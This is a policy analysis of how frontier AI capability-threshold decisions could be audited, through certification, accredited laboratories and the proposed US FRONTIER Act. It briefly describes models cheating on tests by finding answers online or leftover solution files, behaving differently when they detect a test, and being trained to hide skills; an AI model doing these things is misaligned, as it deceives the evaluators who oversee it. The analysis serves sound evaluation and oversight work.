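A management-system certificate could raise confidence in a threshold decision without proving anything about it, because companies that run an orderly management system may also test their models more carefully.

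*Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing language models for software engineering, uses ISO/IEC 42001 certification to judge the "operational maturity" of the company that provides a model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, say that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, but can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence case. Their point is sound, but a company can take due care and still reach a conclusion about a capability threshold that its evidence does not support.

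BSI (2025), which sells certification, goes much further in a brochure. It tells companies that the certificate signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use", although the standard sets no such level. Kavanagh (2026), who led AI governance at AWS and Microsoft and now sells training in the subject, calls certification a genuine achievement in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, but says it reveals "almost nothing" about whether a specific AI system is behaving safely. He wants companies to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific setting.

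Audits could plausibly improve testing a little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and notes that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. It also warns that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. The reviews it proposes would look directly at a developer's safety framework, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that leaves the framework out would probably improve testing less.

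Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a certificate could add. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an outsider gives Tarn's decision a 0.70 probability of being valid. Suppose also that a developer has a 0.95 probability of holding a certificate if its decision is valid and 0.85 if it is not. The two figures are close because most of the audit concerns other things. Then:

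P(valid, given a certificate) = (0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.30) = 0.665 ÷ 0.920 ≈ 0.72

The certificate raises the outsider's confidence from 70 to 72 per cent.

Suppose an independent team repeats the test with its own elicitation. A valid decision has a 0.90 probability of passing this replication, and an invalid one 0.30. By the same formula, a decision that passes has a probability of 0.63 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.88, of being valid. The comparison is easier to follow with 1,000 decisions, of which 700 are valid.

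| Evidence | Valid decisions with it | Invalid decisions with it | Share that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer holds a certificate | 665 | 255 | 72% |
| Decision passed a replication | 630 | 90 | 88% |

The replication is more informative because it screens out 210 of the 300 invalid decisions, while certification screens out 45. For a certificate to be as informative, certifiers would have to refuse about two in three of the developers with invalid decisions. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, adding a certificate to a passed replication raises the probability that the decision is valid only from 88 to 89 per cent.

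With these numbers, the lack of a certificate would be more informative than having one. Only 35 of the 80 decisions by uncertified developers (44 per cent) would be valid. In practice, the lack of a certificate is unreliable evidence because a company may never have applied for one.

The replication figures also depend on the second team trying harder or using a different method. If it reused Tarn's prompt and left out the search tool, it would get about 38 per cent again, and an invalid decision would pass nearly as often as a valid one.

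All these results depend on the chosen probabilities. Estimating them properly would require a set of threshold decisions by certified and uncertified developers, and a record of which decisions later proved invalid. This comparison would be very hard to make because there are only a few frontier developers and most are certified. The certificate also applies to the organisation as a whole, so it supports each of Tarn's decisions equally and cannot help anyone tell which were sound and which were careless.

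### Yearly audits and frequent releases

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how far yearly surveillance audits can fall behind. The company's February 2026 risk report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. By 1 September, it had also released Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At least three of those releases came with a separate CB-2 decision, including Opus 5, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold.

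Five models in roughly half a year is a rate of eight to ten a year. An auditor who visits once a year could first look at a decision about six months after it was made, on average, and by then the developer has probably released several newer models.

Developers can revise their assessment of a model's capabilities much faster than auditors can respond. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, it said it had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, then introduced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

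Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews whenever a company releases a model or has a serious incident. They also recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A yearly management-system audit fits the occasional deep assessments fairly well. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even in the most thorough version of their proposal, though they also discuss reviews triggered by events.

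Hollis could visit more often, or agree with Tarn to audit each release. An auditor might then find an ignored result or a skipped test before much harm was done. More frequent audits would not have helped with the 200 tasks, because an auditor who arrived the morning after the test would have found the same complete logs and the same score of 38 per cent.

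## Could accredited testing or claim verification do what a management-system audit cannot?

An accredited laboratory might have caught the weak elicitation in Tarn's 200-task test because it would have tested the model itself, whereas Hollis only had to check that Tarn followed its own procedure. But even a competent laboratory can run a test that doesn't suit the decision it is meant to inform.

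### What each kind of body could attest

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories. Infinita Lab's *ISO/IEC 17025 Accredited Testing Laboratory Services*, a vendor's summary, lists competent staff, validated methods, traceable measurements and proper reporting among its requirements. Laboratories must also estimate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*, a page from South Korea's accreditation body, describes accreditation as approval of competence "in certain fields", so accreditation to test steel does not show competence to test AI. A laboratory's report on Tarn's model would give a score, its uncertainty and the method. It could also state that the score is below 50 per cent, but that cut-off would still be Tarn's choice.

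Under ISO/IEC 17029, a body examines someone else's claim. It could verify from logs that the model completed 76 of 200 tasks, or confirm as plausible the claim that the model will not give novices meaningful help. The second attestation would come closest to what an outsider wants to know, because it would be about Tarn's conclusion. But the standard is generic and relies on a separate programme of rules for each field to specify what evidence a claim needs. A programme for capability threshold decisions would have to cover elicitation, the choice of tasks, error and the cut-off. Without one, Tarn could submit the easier claim about the 76 tasks.

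ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which often depends on professional judgement. An expert panel makes a similar kind of judgement when it decides whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. An accreditation body could check whether the experts were competent and impartial and used a consistent procedure, but it could not remove real disagreement between them, as happened among the three chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1.

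A product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 would use tests and inspections to decide whether a specific version of the model meets published requirements. If Tarn then retrained the model or gave it new tools, the certifier would have to decide whether the certificate still applied.

| Standard | What the body could attest about Tarn's model | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The model's score, with its uncertainty, by a stated method | A method validated for the purpose |
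| ISO/IEC 17029 | Tarn's claim is true, or plausible for a stated use | Rules on the evidence for such claims |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | In the inspectors' judgement, the model meets stated requirements | Requirements, and experts able to apply them |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | This version of the model meets published requirements | A definition of an acceptable model |

### The 200 tasks in an accredited laboratory

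Suppose an invented laboratory called Merrow seeks accreditation for Tarn's test. It must first validate the method, which means showing that it suits its intended use. How hard this is depends on how Merrow words that use. If Merrow says the test measures how many of the 200 tasks a model completes with a standard prompt, validation is easy and 38 per cent is a correct result. If Merrow says the test estimates how much help a determined novice could get, it must show that a better prompt or a search tool would make little difference, and a few trial runs with the search tool would show that this is false.

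An accreditation body's technical assessor could insist on the second wording. If the assessor accepted the first, Merrow would be accredited for a test that cannot support Tarn's decision.

Merrow would also have to consider sources of uncertainty that Tarn's margin of 6.7 percentage points left out, such as grading mistakes, differences between repeated runs and the effect of the prompt.

Traceability is harder to establish. A shop's scales are traceable if a chain of calibrations, each with a known uncertainty, links them to the kilogram. No comparable unit exists for how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Merrow could record the exact model version, tasks, prompts and settings so that another laboratory could repeat the test, but that record would not link the score to the danger the model poses.

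### How laboratories score their agreement

*Proficiency Testing and Interlaboratory Comparisons*, a consultant's guide from ISOBudgets, defines an interlaboratory comparison as two or more laboratories testing the same or similar items under conditions set in advance. In proficiency testing, an organiser uses such a comparison to judge each laboratory against an assigned value, the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. Organisers can also seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17043, which the French accreditation body Cofrac lists on its page *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*.

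The En score, a common measure of agreement, divides the difference between two results by their combined expanded uncertainty. An expanded uncertainty is a margin meant to contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from the Eurachem network of analytical laboratories, treats a score between −1 and 1 as acceptable.

Tarn's result was 38 per cent, and the team with the search tool got 61 per cent. With the second result as the reference:

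En = (38 − 61) ÷ √(6.7² + 6.8²) = −23 ÷ 9.5 ≈ −2.4

Tarn clearly fails. If anything, the formula understates the disagreement, because it treats the two sampling errors as independent even though both teams used the same 200 tasks.

A laboratory can pass by reporting a wide margin of uncertainty. If Tarn had reported 38 per cent plus or minus 25 points, its En score would have been about −0.9. But its interval would then have reached 63 per cent, well above the cut-off, so the result could not have justified releasing the model without safeguards. A laboratory therefore has a reason not to understate its uncertainty, because it could fail, and a reason not to exaggerate it, because its results would be less useful.

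The organiser can instead set the tolerance itself by using a z score, which is the difference divided by a standard deviation the organiser chooses. Eurachem describes a z score from −2 to 2 as acceptable and one of 3 or more in either direction as unacceptable. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Tarn would score −4.6, whatever uncertainty it reported.

### When governments tested the same model

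Government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have compared results in much this way, though without grading each other. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024.

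| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), exact answers | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 accuracy score | 77.5% | 73.3% ± 0.4 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, the institutes used the same general prompting method but got results more than five points apart. They shared code and logs, and traced the difference to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. An auditor could have found complete records at every institute without noticing the problem.

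On the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than it did in the British team's test. The En score for the British result against the American one is about −19 if the published margins are 95 per cent intervals, or −9 if they are standard errors. Both teams' margins were tiny because, like Tarn's, they left out the effect of the prompt.

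The three reading scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Suppose Tarn's test is equally sensitive to prompting, and Merrow combines this figure with the test's sampling error of 3.4 points. The expanded uncertainty becomes:

2 × √(3.4² + 4.7²) ≈ 11.6

Tarn's interval would then run from about 26 to almost 50 per cent, close to the cut-off. That might have made Tarn hesitate, but 61 per cent would still be far above the interval. The formula also treats prompting as equally likely to raise or lower a score, whereas weak prompting mostly lowers it.

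*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third looked at AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, stress that the exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rate models. In its cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 hacking puzzles from the hard Cybench set and 79 from the easier Intercode set. The models made ten attempts at each puzzle. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

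Most settings mattered less than the testers expected. The better model solved 67.5 per cent of Intercode puzzles with the basic prompt and about 62 to 63 per cent with two more elaborate ones. Doubling the amount of text it could process made almost no difference. Extra effort therefore does not always improve elicitation, and a laboratory has to measure whether it helped. However, the comparison covered only a few prompts and settings, and when the testers removed a tool, the models often found a simple workaround.

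Tarn ran each task once. When Seah and colleagues repeated their tests, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. Someone who needs only one success can keep trying, so an average over single runs like Tarn's can understate the danger.

Some of the test equipment was also faulty. An AI scan of the Intercode logs found that in about half of the runs the model tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. Nearly all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles had internet access failures. A broken test can therefore cause a low score, and an accredited laboratory would be expected to check its equipment for such faults.

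### Laboratories can agree and all be wrong

The En score in Tarn's case worked because a second team had tried harder. Suppose instead that three laboratories all use Tarn's standard prompt and get 36, 38 and 40 per cent. If the organiser takes their average as the assigned value, all three pass, with En scores no larger than about 0.3 in size. If a fourth laboratory adds the search tool and gets 61 per cent, its En score is about 2.9 and it fails, although it is the only one that found what the model can do.

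Eurachem lists five ways to set an assigned value, some of them independent of the participants' results. For dangerous capabilities, the organiser should use the highest genuine score rather than the average. A genuine score of 61 per cent proves that the model can complete that many tasks, while a score of 38 per cent shows only that one team got no further.

The organiser would have to check that the score was genuine, because models sometimes cheat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives examples such as searching for a test's answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment.

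### What accredited AI testers do today

South Korea had accredited laboratories for AI tests by 2024. GCA Korea's *Second General Meeting of the Industrial Artificial Intelligence International Certification Forum Held* reports that an industry forum had designated accredited laboratories for six international AI standards. In June 2024, Hyundai AutoEver received the country's first AI test report based on an international standard, for a vision system that detects surface defects. According to The Asia Business Daily, a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan later added ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring machine learning performance, to the scope of its KOLAS accreditation.

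These tests suit accreditation because the right answers are known. A laboratory that knows which panels are scratched can count the system's mistakes. Nobody knows the most a model could do to help a novice, so a laboratory can't check an estimate of it in the same way.

Security testing is a closer comparison, since a product can look secure because the testers gave up too soon. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that Cofrac has accredited CLR Labs to ISO/IEC 17025 for evaluations of biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, evaluators rate an attack partly by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. A capability test could specify elicitation in a similar way, for example as four weeks' work by three specialists with commonly available tools, so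 that readers would at least know how much effort went into the result.

Accredited inspection of AI also exists. ANAB (2026) announced in June that NVIDIA's Halos laboratory was its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots, under ISO/IEC 17020. The laboratory inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's own Halos products, so it has a commercial interest in its clients' success. ANAB's accreditation is meant to assure others that the laboratory is impartial despite this interest. A developer wanting to run its own accredited inspection body for models could cite this as a precedent, but outsiders would have good reason to object.

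Singapore has gone further with generative AI, outside the ISO system. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a scheme that accredits firms to test generative AI applications. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). In October 2026, IMDA's chief executive named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

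The AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's finances, track record and capacity, and compares its claimed testing services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The published criteria do not mention measurement uncertainty or comparisons between testers. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system. The chief executive said that each firm is recognised for specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

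None of these announcements mentions tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In Britain, UKAS's guidance *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* covers accredited bodies' own use of AI and adds no requirements. It would still affect a laboratory that used a language model to grade answers, as many evaluators do. UKAS expects accredited bodies to notify it of plans to use AI and explain how far they rely on the system.

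### Written methods for testing AI

A laboratory can be accredited for a method it developed itself, but an agreed method is easier for assessors to check and for other laboratories to repeat. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* (2025) reports on a new international overview of AI system testing, which extends software-testing standards to data quality, model performance and bias. ETRI, the Korean research institute that led the project, says it took five years.

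More specific methods are being developed. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, to make results easier to reproduce and compare (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*). In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests, which were open for public comment in February (NIST, 2026).

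The International Network's guide, completed in July 2026, builds on CAISI's draft and covers elicitation in more detail. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, justify their choice of tasks and record every change of prompt. They should develop prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the tasks used to develop them, and evaluators may overestimate the model.

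The International Network's guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final result, with a smaller share for tuning when the collection of tasks is large. If Merrow kept 50 of Tarn's 200 tasks for the final result and again got 61 per cent, its margin would grow from 6.8 to about 13.5 points. Tarn's En score would shrink to about −1.5, still a failure, but Merrow's own interval would run from about 47 to 75 per cent and include the cut-off. Merrow would need more tasks to show that the model was above the cut-off.

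The guide covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, expert judgement and studies of how much a model helps people, the kinds of evidence that mattered most in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 decision. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a laboratory could follow all its advice and still draw the wrong conclusion from a score.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model evaluations that demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network. An accredited laboratory could supply much of the evidence for reproducibility, but showing external validity, meaning that a result holds outside the test, would be much harder.

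### Which obstacles will time remove?

Agreed methods are scarce mostly because they take time to develop. Institutes took under two years to move from comparing mathematics scores to publishing a guide, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will next focus particularly on agents. Formal standards take much longer, and a method can go out of date when models or tools improve. Accreditation bodies can partly address this by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods without a new assessment each time. A government could also prescribe methods as a condition of a licence.

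The need for secrecy is also a practical problem. Published test questions on weapons could help people misuse a model, and developers might train on them, deliberately or not. UK AISI summarises the Canadian institute's approach as explaining an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive questions. Organisers of proficiency tests already hide the right answers from participants. They could give the tasks only to a few secure laboratories, but then no one else could judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger.

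The lack of reference values is partly solvable. An organiser could train a model to a known level of skill, then train it to hide that skill unless a user finds the right approach. Laboratories that failed to recover the skill would fail the test, and an accreditation body could use the results to assess how well laboratories elicit hidden capabilities. The test would not supply a reference value for Tarn's next model, because nobody knows that model's highest possible score.

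That limit is inherent. To show that a model is below a threshold, Tarn needs an upper bound on what people could get the model to do, but each test gives only a lower bound. Better elicitation can raise the lower bound, but it doesn't show that nobody will raise it further. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and more careful laboratory procedure alone may not reveal this.

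Developers can allow for unknown improvements with a safety margin, which they would have to base on a record of earlier models. If those models typically gained 23 points from later elicitation, Tarn could require a score below 27 per cent before treating a model as below its cut-off of 50. Its original result of 38 per cent would then have led to extra safeguards. The margin might still be too small for a model that gained more from a new tool.

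Choosing a cut-off means deciding how much extra risk is acceptable. Experiments cannot determine that, though they can show how a model's score relates to the success of novices who use it.

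## How would federal bills in the United States license evaluators of frontier models?

No federal law in the United States yet licenses evaluators of frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the biggest developers would have to hire one. Nobody could act as an IVO without a licence, whereas a certifier such as Hollis can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation.

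An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, which Hollis does not have to do when it audits Tarn's management system.

### Which developers would the bill cover?

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on how much the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

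| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
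| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company enters a tier only if it meets both financial conditions. If Tarn sold to American customers, had earned $400 million in three years and had spent $2 billion on AI development, it would be a large developer and would need a compliance auditor but not an IVO. A start-up that spent $12 billion before its first sale would stay in the lowest tier and need neither, however capable its model was.

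Obernolte argues that the bill rightly focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin says it affects only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Sparing small companies the cost of an assessment is reasonable, but size is an imperfect guide to danger. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and financial limits by regulation but could not lower them. If better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

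The bill covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

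### Two checks with different legal forms

The bill separates the compliance audit (section 4(c)) from the adequacy assessment (section 5).

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large |
| Who does it | A competent third party, without a licence | A licensed IVO |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
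| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Payment | Must not depend on the result | No specific rule in the bill |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | No special protection | Immunity from almost all claims |

A compliance auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer chooses the auditor without needing official approval, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. A developer that hired an unqualified auditor would risk a civil penalty. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation per day. However, a federal or state attorney general would first have to notice the problem and go to court.

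Hollis could do much of this work with its existing skills if it hired people who understand frontier models. It might struggle to also certify Tarn's management system, because the compliance report must include any recommendations for improving how Tarn follows its framework, and ISO/IEC 42006 restricts the advice a certifier may give its clients.

The developer would have to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Customers would learn what the auditor found, which they cannot learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the audit would not catch Tarn's mistake, because Tarn followed its own framework, which specified a standard prompt and no search tool.

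There is a good practical case for separating the two checks. Many audit firms can compare records with a published procedure, but few people can judge whether a test of biological capability is adequate, so separation leaves those few free for the harder check. The drawback is that a developer like Tarn would get only the easier one.

The two checks partly overlap in the bill. It defines an IVO's assessment as covering adequacy, but the developer must also send the Commerce Department a summary of the IVO's "determination regarding the developer's conformance with its frontier AI framework", so an IVO would apparently have to assess compliance too. The bill also does not stop one firm from doing both jobs for the same developer, though the department's conflict-of-interest rules could.

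### Getting a licence

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, would issue the licences. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules, after publishing a draft for comment. Under section 3(c), an applicant would have to submit a plan that describes:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use
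- how it would prescribe corrective action and assess whether developers had taken it
- how its methods would keep pace with changes in model development
- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

Under the bill, applicants would propose their own methods and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods were adequate, whereas an accreditation body compares a certifier with a published standard. The bill's approach would let methods improve without a new law or standard, but it could also lead IVOs to use very different methods. A developer could then hire the IVO most likely to approve of it. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could limit this.

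Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses mitigate catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. No applicant could meet this condition if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend better safeguards but cannot make a developer adopt them. The Under Secretary would probably have to read it as requiring methods good enough to find serious problems.

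Even that would require a judgement on elicitation. If an applicant proposed giving testers four weeks to get the best performance from a model, the Under Secretary would need to know whether that was enough, and there is no agreed answer. The rules must include procedures for forming expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, so biosecurity specialists could advise, but the Under Secretary would make the decision.

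The applicant must also demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from one client. The rules would require IVOs to report their funding and revenue, and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. A loose definition of independence would achieve little, but a strict one could exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because they have worked for developers or been paid to test their models. The definition also has to allow developers to pay IVOs, since the bill has developers retain them and provides no public funding.

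The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, their independence and barriers to entry. These reports would give Congress some warning if the market was not working.

### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence in any of six situations:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
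2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
4. Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
5. Changes in technology make its methods obsolete.
6. It fails to meet its obligations under section 5.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem in a report, recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the failure happened because the developer did not act. This seems fair, since the IVO cannot control the developer. It also gives the IVO a reason to report anything that might later matter, and perhaps to recommend more safeguards than a model needs.

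The fourth ground is hard to apply because disasters are rare. Suppose an IVO wrongly approves five models, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.97^5, or about 86 per cent, so a bad assessor would probably look like a good one. A disaster can also follow a sound assessment, because an event with a one in a thousand chance sometimes happens. The Under Secretary would learn more by having someone repeat the IVO's tests than by waiting for harm.

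The fifth ground has no close equivalent in ordinary accreditation. An IVO could lose its licence without doing anything wrong, for example if models learned to recognise its tests. This protects the public from outdated methods, but it could discourage firms from investing in the business. The bill lists no milder penalty, such as suspension, although the Under Secretary could write rules on corrective action.

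### What a licensed assessor could do

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. Any security measures the developer imposed would have to be narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. Hollis has no comparable right of access.

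The bill does not specifically mention a right to run new tests on a model. The terms "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary" probably cover it, but a developer could dispute how much computing time an IVO needs or how far safeguards must be lifted for its tests. Licensing rules that settled these questions in advance would prevent many disputes.

An IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

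If new information led the IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days. Hollis, by contrast, generally has to keep what it learns about Tarn confidential.

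Jim Germer argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that the bill is a meaningful step, but oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill's text supports his point about records. IVOs and developers must keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to log every capability test as it happens. If a Tarn manager discarded a run where the model scored 57 per cent, a later assessor might never learn of it. The Under Secretary could require full logs through the minimum rules for safety frameworks.

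An IVO could give part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, such as a laboratory. The IVO would remain responsible for the result, and the specialist would have to meet the same conditions on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Small specialist laboratories could then contribute without running a whole assessment. But a laboratory that also works for developers might fail the independence test, even if it had the best biologists.

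The bill forbids a developer from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but surprisingly, it has no matching rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary could add one. Even with that rule, an IVO with three or four possible clients would have a strong reason not to lose any of them. Evidence from other industries could help show whether auditors in this position find less than they should.

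Section 5 would give IVOs unusually broad legal protection. Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the applicable rules would not count as having committed wilful misconduct. The exception does not cover property damage, so if a model that an IVO had knowingly misreported destroyed $5 billion of property, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

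Supporters of this protection can argue that few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them, and that insurers might refuse to cover such large losses. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the shield must cover deliberate misconduct that destroys property. The shield also removes one of the main reasons for an IVO to be careful. An IVO could still lose its licence, and one that lied to the government could face prosecution under other federal laws, but section 5 provides for civil penalties only against developers.

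### Who would judge a threshold decision?

The developer would still decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Its framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, assesses each model against them, and uses the results in that decision. It must also explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds. The bill does not require this third party to be licensed.

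An IVO would come closest to judging whether the decision was valid. But section 5 makes it responsible for the framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks", and does not explicitly mention individual threshold decisions. Weak elicitation leaves a risk undetected, so the responsibility for mitigation would not cover it. An IVO could address Tarn's error only by treating it as a defect in the framework or the risk monitoring.

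Suppose Tarn grew into a very large developer and kept its 200-task test. A competent IVO would see that the framework allowed testers to use one prompt and no search tool. It could ask Merrow to repeat the test with better elicitation, which would give a result of 61 per cent. The IVO would then report a deficiency and recommend better tests and extra safeguards. A less careful IVO might only read the framework and accept the test because 200 tasks seemed like enough.

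The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" the IVO's findings, but would not have to. The text appears to allow a different IVO to do this assessment. That would be independent replication, which does the most to raise confidence in a decision.

Nobody would have to approve a decision before release, so a developer could release a model in February and first learn in June that its test had been inadequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. The developer must describe its response truthfully, and the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's negative opinion, but only an emergency order would directly stop the model. Such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and a badly supported threshold decision may not meet that standard.

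The first reports could also take years to arrive. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If that licence came nine months after enactment, developers would have until month 21 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not be due until month 27. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of eight to ten releases a year, one developer could release 18 to 22 models in those 27 months. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

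### Can anyone measure whether benefits outweigh risk?

An IVO must judge a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if:

B > p × L

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

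Suppose Tarn's model would bring benefits worth $2 billion, and the catastrophe is a biological attack that kills 20,000 people. If an assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss is $200 billion, so the model passes if the probability of the attack is below 2 ÷ 200, or 1 per cent. One expert might estimate the probability at 0.2 per cent, for an expected loss of $0.4 billion, and the model would pass. Another might estimate it at 3 per cent, for an expected loss of $6 billion, and the model would fail.

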